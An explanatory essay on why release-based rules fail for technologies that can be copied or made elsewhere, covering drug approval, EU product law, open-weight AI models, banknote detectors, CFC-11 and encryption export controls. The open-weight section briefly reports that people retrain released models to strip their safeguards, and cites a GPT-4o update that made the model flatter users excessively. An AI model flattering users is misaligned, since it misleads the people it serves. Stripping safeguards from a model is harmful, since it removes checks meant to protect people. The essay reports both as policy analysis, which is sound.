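# Technologies that spread without a deployment chokepoint, and what that means for AI rules

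## Why rules attach to a product's release, and how a technology can skip it

Most product safety law begins to apply at the release event, the moment when a company sells a product, ships it abroad, puts it to work or otherwise offers it to other people. A drug company needs approval before the first sale, a toy maker must finish its safety paperwork before the toy reaches a shop, and several AI laws and proposals work the same way. Lawmakers assume, usually without having to say so, that people can get the product only after the release event. For some technologies, that assumption is false. People copy them, make them at home or get them from a country with other rules, and the release rule then has no effect on what they hold, often without anyone having broken it.

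### What medicine regulators gain from a release event

Medicines are the clearest example, because the United States regulated them for three decades before it added a release check. The drug law of 1906 did not let the government review products before they went on sale, according to *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, a short history by USP, which sets American drug standards. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

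Ballentine (1981) recounted the case in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the bottle contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have seized it. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They worked through shipping records and order slips, including 20,000 sales slips in one establishment, and tracked down 200 salesmen. They recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons made, and the other six gallons or so caused all the deaths.

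The recall went as well as it did because the elixir had one manufacturer, named on the bottle, and because it was a physical product, so nobody could drink what inspectors took away. The FDA had no say before the first shipment until Congress gave it one in 1938. Under the current text of *§ 355. New drugs* (govinfo), nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective.

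The first version of the check was rather weak. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an AI approval system, recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to object until 1962, when Congress extended the period to 180 days and added trials of effectiveness. Even under the earlier rules, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application for thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects. *Certified Safe* reports 17 affected births in the United States and a disaster in Germany and England.

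A drug company pays for laboratory studies and then for trials on thousands of patients, and it earns nothing from the drug until the regulator approves it. This gives the regulator leverage. The company brings the regulator evidence that the regulator would otherwise have to look for, and it has a strong reason to answer questions during a review of six to ten months. The release also determines who is responsible for the product. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, responsibility falls on the importer who brings the product onto the EU market.

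In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would apply this model to AI, with models released only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. By July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). People can reasonably disagree about whether such a check would be worth its burden, but that depends first on whether a check at release would reach the models people end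 up using.

### Deployment, export and placing on the market

Lawyers attach rules to at least three different events that ordinary speech lumps together as "release".

In the European Union, product rules attach when a product is placed on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a manual on product rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), calls this "the most decisive point in time" for applying them. The test applies to each unit rather than each type of product, so a firm that sells ten thousand identical kettles places a product on the market ten thousand times. The product doesn't have to change hands, because an offer or agreement is enough once it has been made. *Definition of 'placing on the market' before and after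 the UK leaves the EU*, a UK government guidance note from before Brexit, gives the example of goods that a British firm has sold to an EU customer but that are still in transit. Those goods count as placed on the market from the date of the deal.

An export does not require a sale. The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulation calls a "deemed export".

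Deployment has the loosest meaning. It means putting a system to work, for customers or for the firm that built it, though people in the AI industry often use the word only for offering a model to the public. The EU's AI Act does not define deployment. The closest terms it defines, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are "deployer" and "putting into service". A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for a firm's own use.

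Deploying a product, exporting it and placing it on the market are separate events, and a rule tied to one does not cover the other two. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a laser cutter and writes the software that runs it. The company deploys the cutter when its own staff start cutting metal with it, but this is neither an export nor a placing on the market. It exports the source code when an engineer shows it to a colleague who is in Ohio on a work visa, even though nothing has crossed a border or been sold. It places a finished cutter on the EU market when it confirms an order from a workshop in Lyon, possibly days before the cutter ships.

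### Copying, making and buying abroad

A control point is any actor, object or event to which a rule attaches. A chokepoint is a point that nearly everyone must pass to get or use a technology, and where someone can stop them. Massengill's loading dock would have been both. Lawmakers can choose the control point, but whether it is also a chokepoint depends on what other ways people have to get or use the technology. Any way of getting the technology without passing the control point is a bypass route.

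Copying is the route that the elixir did not allow. A shop sells one sewing pattern for a child's costume, the buyer photocopies it, and by the end of term twenty families have it. The publisher made one sale. According to the Blue Guide, occasional supply by hobbyists does not in principle count as business, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) leave deals between consumers out of the rules altogether. So nineteen of the twenty patterns came into being without any release event, and no inspector will find sales slips for them. (Copyright law may have something to say about the photocopier, but that is a rule on the act of copying, which is a different control point.)

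Rules that attach to a product's release also usually exclude things people make for their own use. A grandfather who builds a cot for a new baby has placed nothing on the market, so the cot does not have to meet the EU's general safety requirement, as it would if he sold cots as a business. The Blue Guide excludes products made for one's own use unless a particular law covers them, and even those laws do not extend to a private person who occasionally makes something outside business. The exemption creates little risk with cots, because few people build them and a bad one endangers one child. The risk is greater where a thing made for the maker's own use can harm strangers, or where the maker is a large company and "own use" covers everything its staff do with a product before anyone outside has seen it.

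The rules are harder to apply to goods supplied from another country. If a tourist buys a hairdryer in New York and carries it home to Lisbon for her own use, nobody has placed it on the Union market, because the Blue Guide exempts what consumers buy in person abroad for personal use. If she had ordered it online from a seller who ships to the Union, the rules would have applied in full, at least in principle. Nordic trade associations complained in a paper from Dansk Erhverv (2025), the Danish chamber of commerce, that an EU company must check a Chinese product if a shop sells it, but not if the customer orders it from the Chinese seller through an online marketplace. The associations have an interest in this complaint because they represent shops that compete with those marketplaces, but a European Commission communication on e-commerce describes much the same problem, a surge of directly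 imported goods that has worsened the risk from non-compliant products. EU product law also puts no duties on end-users, even where no responsible firm is present in the Union, according to the UK government note.

Parliament could redraft the rules to cover the tourist's hairdryer, if it thought the effort worthwhile. The hairdryer sent by parcel needs a different fix, because the rules already cover it but there is no one within reach to hold responsible.

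### Hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, compares its output with what it should have been, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this until the output is good. To use the finished model, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and turns the result back into words. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as capturing what the model has learned.

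*Certified Safe* reports that by 2024 the most capable models cost more than a hundred million dollars to train. Yet the weights are a single computer file, and whoever obtains it is in practice as well placed as if they had trained the model themselves. They still need hardware to run it, which is a substantial requirement for the largest models, but they do not need the developer.

The location of the model file is therefore what matters for a rule. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. The user sends a question to the server, and only the answer comes back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and change it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) also describes intermediate arrangements and, at the closed end, models that never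 leave the company that made them. "Open-weight" is not quite the same as "open-source". Özcan and colleagues point out that many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, cut off a customer, change the safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down, but loses all of these powers over any copy that somebody has downloaded.

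Monitoring ends because users' questions no longer reach the developer's server. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes. Developers can embed identifying signals in a model so that its descendants can be traced, inspect modified versions that people post publicly, or study abuse of similar hosted models and guess that the same abuse is happening elsewhere. The framework concludes that these indirect methods do not fully replace monitoring. A person who runs a modified copy on a private machine and tells nobody would seem to escape all of them.

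A company that hosts its model can fix a fault for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of its hosted model GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI reversed the update for everybody within days. If OpenAI had published those weights, the flattering version would still be in circulation.

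Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer revoke access to them. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A developer can pursue these aims for downloaded weights but has no way to achieve them. Users lost access to two hosted models when they were withdrawn in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July.

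Safeguards also tend to be lost once a model's weights are released. Users can trivially switch off filters that a developer ships with the weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their built-in safeguards. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

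Hosting a model does not guarantee safety. Users can get around a hosted model's safeguards too, a host may not monitor what its customers do, and if someone steals the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Many people are also drawn to open-weight models because no host observes their use. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can repeat one another's experiments on an unchanged copy, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves.

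Open weights are hard to write rules for because they are released only once. Before publication, a regulator can block the release if the developer is within its reach. Afterwards, anyone who has downloaded the files can use and copy them without going back to the developer, as with a photocopied sewing pattern.

### What a rule designer has to ask

The questions come up in roughly this order.

1. Does nearly everyone who wants the technology pass the point to which the rule attaches, and can someone stop them there?
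2. What did earlier rules achieve against things that people could copy, make or fetch from abroad, such as encryption, open-source software, home biology and unapproved seeds?
3. By which routes does AI capability reach users without a release check?
4. Which AI laws and proposals depend on a release event, and which of those routes do they leave open?
5. Could the rule attach to something else: to chips and computing power, to the developer before the weights are out, or to the hosting sites, cloud services and payment firms that stand between maker and user?
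6. If the capability is going to spread anyway, what can rules on its use accomplish, and what should governments prepare for?
7. Given the evidence on all of these, where should the rule attach?

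## How to test whether a rule controls a point that users must pass

Legal scholars took up a version of the chokepoint problem in the 1980s, with accountants and lawyers in mind.

In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong they could have prevented but did not commit or mainly benefit from. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraud that the police don't know about. Kraakman called the penalty for failing to refuse "gatekeeper liability".

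Kraakman judged gatekeepers' duties by four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and no workable penalty on the wrongdoers can deter it. The gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to prevent it. They must be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to. Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent people, such as an honest client whose accountant starts treating every invoice as suspect.

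Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that when misconduct is deliberate, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers. But a dishonest company still needs some accountant's signature, while a person who can copy a file doesn't need anyone's approval. A test for technologies therefore has to start with whether there is a gatekeeper at all.

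### Five questions

1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it?
2. Can people get the technology without that event?
3. Can an authority see the event and act in time?
4. Can anyone undo the release?
5. If determined users go round the control, who is still covered, and do the people still covered cause the harm in question?

A good answer about the trigger names an event and the party responsible for it, such as a manufacturer shipping a product or an importer taking delivery. If the drafters can describe the event but cannot say who is responsible, they have nobody to fine. Kraakman's condition about incentives also matters, because a firm needs little pressure to enforce the rule if it already loses money from the harm, but a good deal if it earns its living from the people it must turn away. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this financial dependence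 among the familiar flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with the temptation for gatekeepers to put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

To find out whether people can get the technology without passing the point the rule controls, a designer lists the ways around it and estimates how much money, skill and time each would take an ordinary user. A single easy route is enough to fail Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers stop wrongdoers whatever their alternatives. The routes also change once a rule is in force. Napster, an early music-sharing company, ran a central service, so a court could fairly expect it to act when someone pointed out pirated songs. Grokster instead gave people a program that linked their computers directly, without a central server. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005 and the company closed. Zittrain recounts that people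 who already had the program could keep trading music with it, and that near-identical software was available elsewhere.

An authority may be able to see the event but not act in time, or the reverse. Acting in time means acting before the thing has spread beyond recovery or done serious harm, whichever comes first. Kraakman's condition about the cost of detection applies here, and that cost depends on what the gatekeeper has to do. Zittrain summarises three roles that Kraakman distinguished: a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone watches over a client over a long relationship. Bouncers cost little only if the grounds really are simple. It also matters who watches the gatekeeper. Governments enlist private firms because the firms know their own clients and suppliers, but *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an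 article on immigration enforcement, points out that the same knowledge helps a firm that wants to deceive the government.

Kraakman's conditions do not cover whether anyone can undo a release, probably because an accountant's mistake does not give everyone else the means to sign off accounts. Software releases are harder to undo. In 2000, America Online withdrew Gnutella, another file-sharing program, a day after programmers at one of its own companies released it. Within a week, according to Zittrain, outsiders had worked out how it operated and were offering copies and variants. Where nobody can undo a release, the authority has to act beforehand, and even a perfect view of the release as it happens is of little use.

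The last question matters because a control may still be worth having even if determined people get around it. Suppose a town stops shops from selling spray paint to anyone under sixteen. A committed fifteen-year-old graffiti artist will get an older friend to buy it, but the rule will still reduce graffiti if bored children with pocket money do most of the damage. If the committed few do most of it, the rule does little except make school art projects harder. Kraakman's condition that penalties cannot deter the misconduct is a useful check here, because if the police can easily catch the committed few, the town may not need to involve the shops. American officials faced the same division among users over exports of encryption, which ordinary customers and hostile governments both wanted.

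### Banknote detection in copiers and image software

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on the threat that colour copiers and scanners posed to banknotes. In May 2000 the banks' governors authorised work on a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit money. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members, developed the system.

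The system depends on a digital watermark that the note's designers hide in the artwork. According to the trade publication Currency News, the central banks have agreements with manufacturers of copying equipment, and the equipment stops and alerts the user when someone tries to copy a protected note. Adobe put the detector into its image editor Photoshop CS in October 2003. Other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers also had the technology, an Adobe spokesman told GCN (2004), a magazine on government computing. Manufacturers joined voluntarily, according to CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though some countries were considering legislation, import restrictions or a preference for equipped machines in government purchasing.

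The detector in a photocopier responds to an attempt to copy a banknote, so it doesn't matter when the copier was sold or whether the buyer was honest. The manufacturer is responsible for installing the detector, and the machine then refuses to copy notes without any official having to see the attempt. In Kraakman's terms, the machine is a bouncer. It is an exceptionally cheap one because central banks issue a limited number of fixed designs and can mark every one of them. Few other dangerous uses of a machine involve a mark that the machine can detect.

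A forger who prepares can easily avoid the detector by using an old scanner, a program without it or a printing press. But the forger still has to persuade somebody to accept each note, and that person can check the paper and the other security features. One successful forgery also does not give anyone else the means to make more, whereas a leaked file would.

Currency News sorts counterfeiters into amateurs, hobbyists, professionals and state-sponsored operations. A detector in an office copier is well suited to stopping the amateurs, who don't prepare; they photocopy or scan a genuine note as cheaply as they can and spend the copies casually. It does little to stop professionals, against whom central banks rely on the rest of the note's design. CBCDG presents the system as one layer of protection among several.

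It is hard to say how much counterfeiting the detector has prevented. CBCDG reports that counterfeiting remains low overall but does not estimate how much the detector contributed, and its members were improving their notes in other ways over the same years. It is safer to claim that the detector kept an easy new method away from casual users with little inconvenience to everybody else, although some graphic designers complained that it would obstruct lawful pictures of money.

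### CFC production and the emissions nobody reported

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet rays. Manufacturers used one of them, CFC-11, mainly to propel aerosol sprays and make plastic foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, governments banned CFC-11 consumption in developed countries from 1996 and worldwide from 2010, according to the Australian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society's *Rogue CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*.

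The treaty limits production as well as use. Production was a sensible point to control because fairly few chemical companies made CFCs, while an enormous number of households owned products containing them, and nobody can obtain the gas by copying it. The results were good for a long time. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that CFC-11 emissions fell from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 in the decade after 2002. Countries reported almost no production from 2006 onwards, so most of the remaining emissions should have come from old foam.

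The same scientists, most of them at the American agency NOAA, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. At remote measuring sites, its concentration dropped by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. In a simple model of the atmosphere, that slowdown required an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter.

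Montzka and colleagues then looked for explanations other than new production. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, as one would expect from new emissions in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall each autumn together with other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Old foam could explain the figures only if it was releasing its gas about twice as fast as it did fifteen years earlier, which seemed improbable. The scientists concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

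A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the gas. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes as polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate the paths of the plumes and traced them to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, as they explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The source of roughly half the increase remained unidentified, and an article in The Conversation (2019) acknowledged shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions. By then, Chinese authorities had closed some illegal factories. *A decline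 in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reported that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes.

Producers bypassed the ban by making the gas in secret, and the official reports gave no sign of it. A measurement that did not depend on the producers' honesty rescued the ban, but it was slow. Emissions rose after 2012, and scientists published the increase in 2018 and the location in 2019. No one can retrieve the gas, which stays in the air for about 50 years (Associated Press, 2018).

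The delay was tolerable because the harm from CFCs grows with the tonnage emitted. The extra emissions were about 4 percent of the late-1980s peak, though production was probably larger, since some of the gas stays in new foam and will leak out later. The total in the atmosphere kept falling, but more slowly. Montzka said in Technology Networks' *Emissions of an ozone-destroying chemical are rising again* that the damage to the ozone layer should be minor if someone found and controlled the source soon. A secret factory has to keep producing to keep doing harm, and other people's instruments can detect its gas while it does. By contrast, a file leaked once can supply everybody, and there may be no emissions to detect.

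### Why lists of failed controls mislead

A long list of failed controls, compiled to argue that governments cannot control technology, can't show how often controls fail, because its author chose only cases where they did. The list can still show how controls fail, often in useful detail.

Suppose governments adopted 100 controls, of which 80 held and 20 failed. Suppose also that writers discuss half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, because failures make better stories. A reader would then come across ten failures and four successes and infer that about 70 percent of controls fail, when the true figure is 20 percent.

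Some successful controls are deliberately kept quiet. GCN reported that the central banks asked Adobe not to publicise the banknote detector in Photoshop, and people who never try to copy a banknote won't come across it. Failures also go unrecorded when nobody measures them. If nobody had sampled the air, historians would have concluded from official figures that the CFC ban ended production completely. The list can therefore make control look either less or more effective than it is, and assuming that things are better than the list suggests won't correct the error. Banknotes and CFCs are no fairer a sample, since people cite them because control mostly worked.

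A fair comparison starts from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every item on an export control list in a given year or every substance under one treaty. The researcher then decides how to measure success, for example by the share of users stopped or the years of delay gained, and scores every item. Each score needs an estimate of what would have happened without the control, because a technology that hardly anyone wanted will look well controlled even if the rule did nothing. It also needs data from a source other than the people under the rule.

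The researcher can then compare items that people could copy with items that required a factory. The test is whether answers to the five questions, based only on what officials knew when they adopted the rule, would have predicted which controls held. Ideally, the person answering would not know the outcomes, although this is difficult to arrange for famous cases.

### A scoring table

The table below is a blank form to fill in once for each rule. The last column is for a mark of "holds", "partly" or "fails" and the evidence for it. "Unknown" is also allowed, and is better than a guess.

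Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the lines depend on one another. Banknote detection scores badly on bypass but is still useful, because it stops the casual copiers it is meant to stop. If nobody can undo a release, the line on seeing and acting should count only what an authority can do before the release.

| Question | "Holds" if | "Fails" if | Mark and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
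| 1. What event triggers the duty, and who answers for it? | The event is definite, and a named party within reach of the law answers for it | The event is vague, or nobody within reach answers for it | |
| 2. Can people get the technology without that event? | Every bypass route is costly or slow for most users | At least one route is cheap and easy for most users | |
| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | It has evidence independent of the regulated party, and can act before serious harm or irreversible spread | It relies on self-reporting, or learns too late | |
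| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Someone can recover or disable most of what is out | Copies or effects persist whatever anyone does | |
| 5. Who is still covered if determined users go round, and do they cause the harm? | The people still covered cause most of the harm | The people who go round cause most of the harm | |

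## Encryption: what United States export controls stopped and what they did not

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War it was almost entirely a military technology, and the United States government put all of it on the Munitions List, which covers goods whose export the State Department controls as weapons. People could make, sell and use any encryption inside the country, but they needed a licence to export it, and until 1983 they needed a separate licence for each export.

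*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains why this procedure suited arms dealers better than software companies. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a major system. Exporters also had to name the final customer, but software makers sold through dealers who might not know who the buyers were or might not want to say. Diffie and Landau had a stake in the issue. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with products to export, and Whitfield Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret.

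Officials relied on export controls partly because they could not stop people from learning how encryption worked but could still influence which products companies shipped. When academics began to publish serious work on encryption in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal restraints on research and publication. Instead, it got a voluntary scheme under which researchers could send it their papers before publishing them. The scheme began in 1980, and the NSA asked for only a few changes, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

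### The 1992 deal for 40-bit keys

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department struck a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Companies could export products that used either of two RSA methods with little delay if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and the key's length determines how long that takes.

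The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter from a study that Congress requested, reports that in January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested about 830,000 keys a second on one $83,000 graphics computer. Dividing the number of possible keys by that speed gives the time needed to try them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key on that computer |
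|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

On average, the eavesdropper finds the key after trying half the possibilities, and the student found it in 8 days. A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in about a day, so a rich government could hope to break the official Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, which used 56-bit keys. The same computers would need more than 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key. Yet strong encryption costs about as much to build and run as weak encryption.

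The National Research Council's committee could not find any analysis behind the 40-bit limit and supposed that it was a political compromise. It probably satisfied neither side. A company could not rely on 40-bit encryption to protect its product plans, but even weak encryption hindered the NSA if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot sort messages that it cannot read. Encrypted messages stand out when they are rare, but once many people encrypt, recording them all fills the interceptor's disks.

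The deal also limited public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits. This limit was stricter than it sounds, because an attacker can break a public key by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every possibility, so public keys must be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection. The limit continued to cause problems long after the rule ended.

### PGP and the book of source code

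In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, reports that he sped up the work because a Senate bill included a statement that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. PGP was uploaded only to sites in the United States, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), but people abroad soon had it.

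US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. It was not obvious what the offence would have been, because nobody had settled when a program on the internet is exported. As late as 1996, the National Research Council's committee could find no formal document that said whether the export took place when an American uploaded the file or when a foreigner downloaded it. A State Department letter of March 1994 suggested that a site could post encryption software if it admitted only users in the United States and Canada. Alternatively, the site could keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice that it was for Americans and Canadians only. (A foreigner who could read the notice could presumably also read the name of the directory.)

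Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code on paper, in a typeface chosen to be easy to scan. The government did not contest the implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered a book even if a machine could easily read it. Anyone abroad could therefore obtain PGP lawfully by buying the book and scanning it.

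The State Department made the same distinction between paper and disk when Phil Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. It allowed the book to be exported but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed his claims, declining to second-guess what the court regarded as a foreign policy decision.

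### What the courts held in Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. He sued the government in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the export licensing scheme was a prior restraint, because it required people to get official permission before speaking. At the end of that year the government moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down the new rules too in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

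In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel by two votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out the reasoning. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority thought hardly limited their discretion. The process had no firm deadlines, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge objected that most people use source code to make a computer protect their messages and hardly anyone uses it to express ideas, so a rule on exporting it was a rule on conduct.

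The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion less than five months after the panel issued it, and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The withdrawn opinion is not binding on any court. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the case went back to the original panel for reconsideration under new export rules, and the next month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code. Patel's 1997 ruling is the one people still cite, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls it the leading case on encryption and free speech, but it does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

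Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to post encryption programs on his website. He lost in 1998, when a federal trial judge held that source code was "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules. The Sixth Circuit did not withdraw its opinion, so it is the stronger precedent of the two, although it decided less. The court accepted that what code does should count when weighing the government's interest, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would directly reduce them.

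Neither appeals court held that the United States cannot regulate published code, although people often cite these cases as proof of that. The Bernstein majority objected largely to the officials' unlimited discretion and to the lack of deadlines and court review, problems that a better-drafted licensing rule could have fixed. The Supreme Court never considered the question, because the government changed the rule first.

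### The January 2000 rule

The government had tried several compromises before it gave up. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key and built-in access for government agencies, but few adopted it. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products. Jarvis and Martin attribute the failure of the key-recovery policy mainly to industry's argument that it would stunt the growth of American technology companies abroad, though they rely partly on interviews with only about a dozen participants.

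In September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen the controls, while a bill to do the same was on its way to the floor of the House of Representatives. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to private users everywhere except in a few embargoed countries. They could sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments too, but needed a licence to sell those governments anything more specialised.

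The rule treated published source code separately. If the author did not charge a fee for commercial use, anyone could export the code without a review or a licence. They only had to send the agency the code or its internet address by the time of the first export, and an email was enough. The agency also stated that posting code where anyone could download it did not in itself count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. Foreign programmers could build products from the code without asking the US government for permission. Diffie and Landau doubted that the notice requirement achieved much, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In 2011 the government went further and removed publicly available mass-market encryption software from the export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*).

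### How much strong encryption people could get abroad

The best-known evidence that the controls had failed is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University. It counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods with keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers judged that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average.

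The researchers extended a database that a security company, Trusted Information Systems, had kept since 1993. They asked for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. They acknowledged that they had little time and money. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for the security software company Network Associates.

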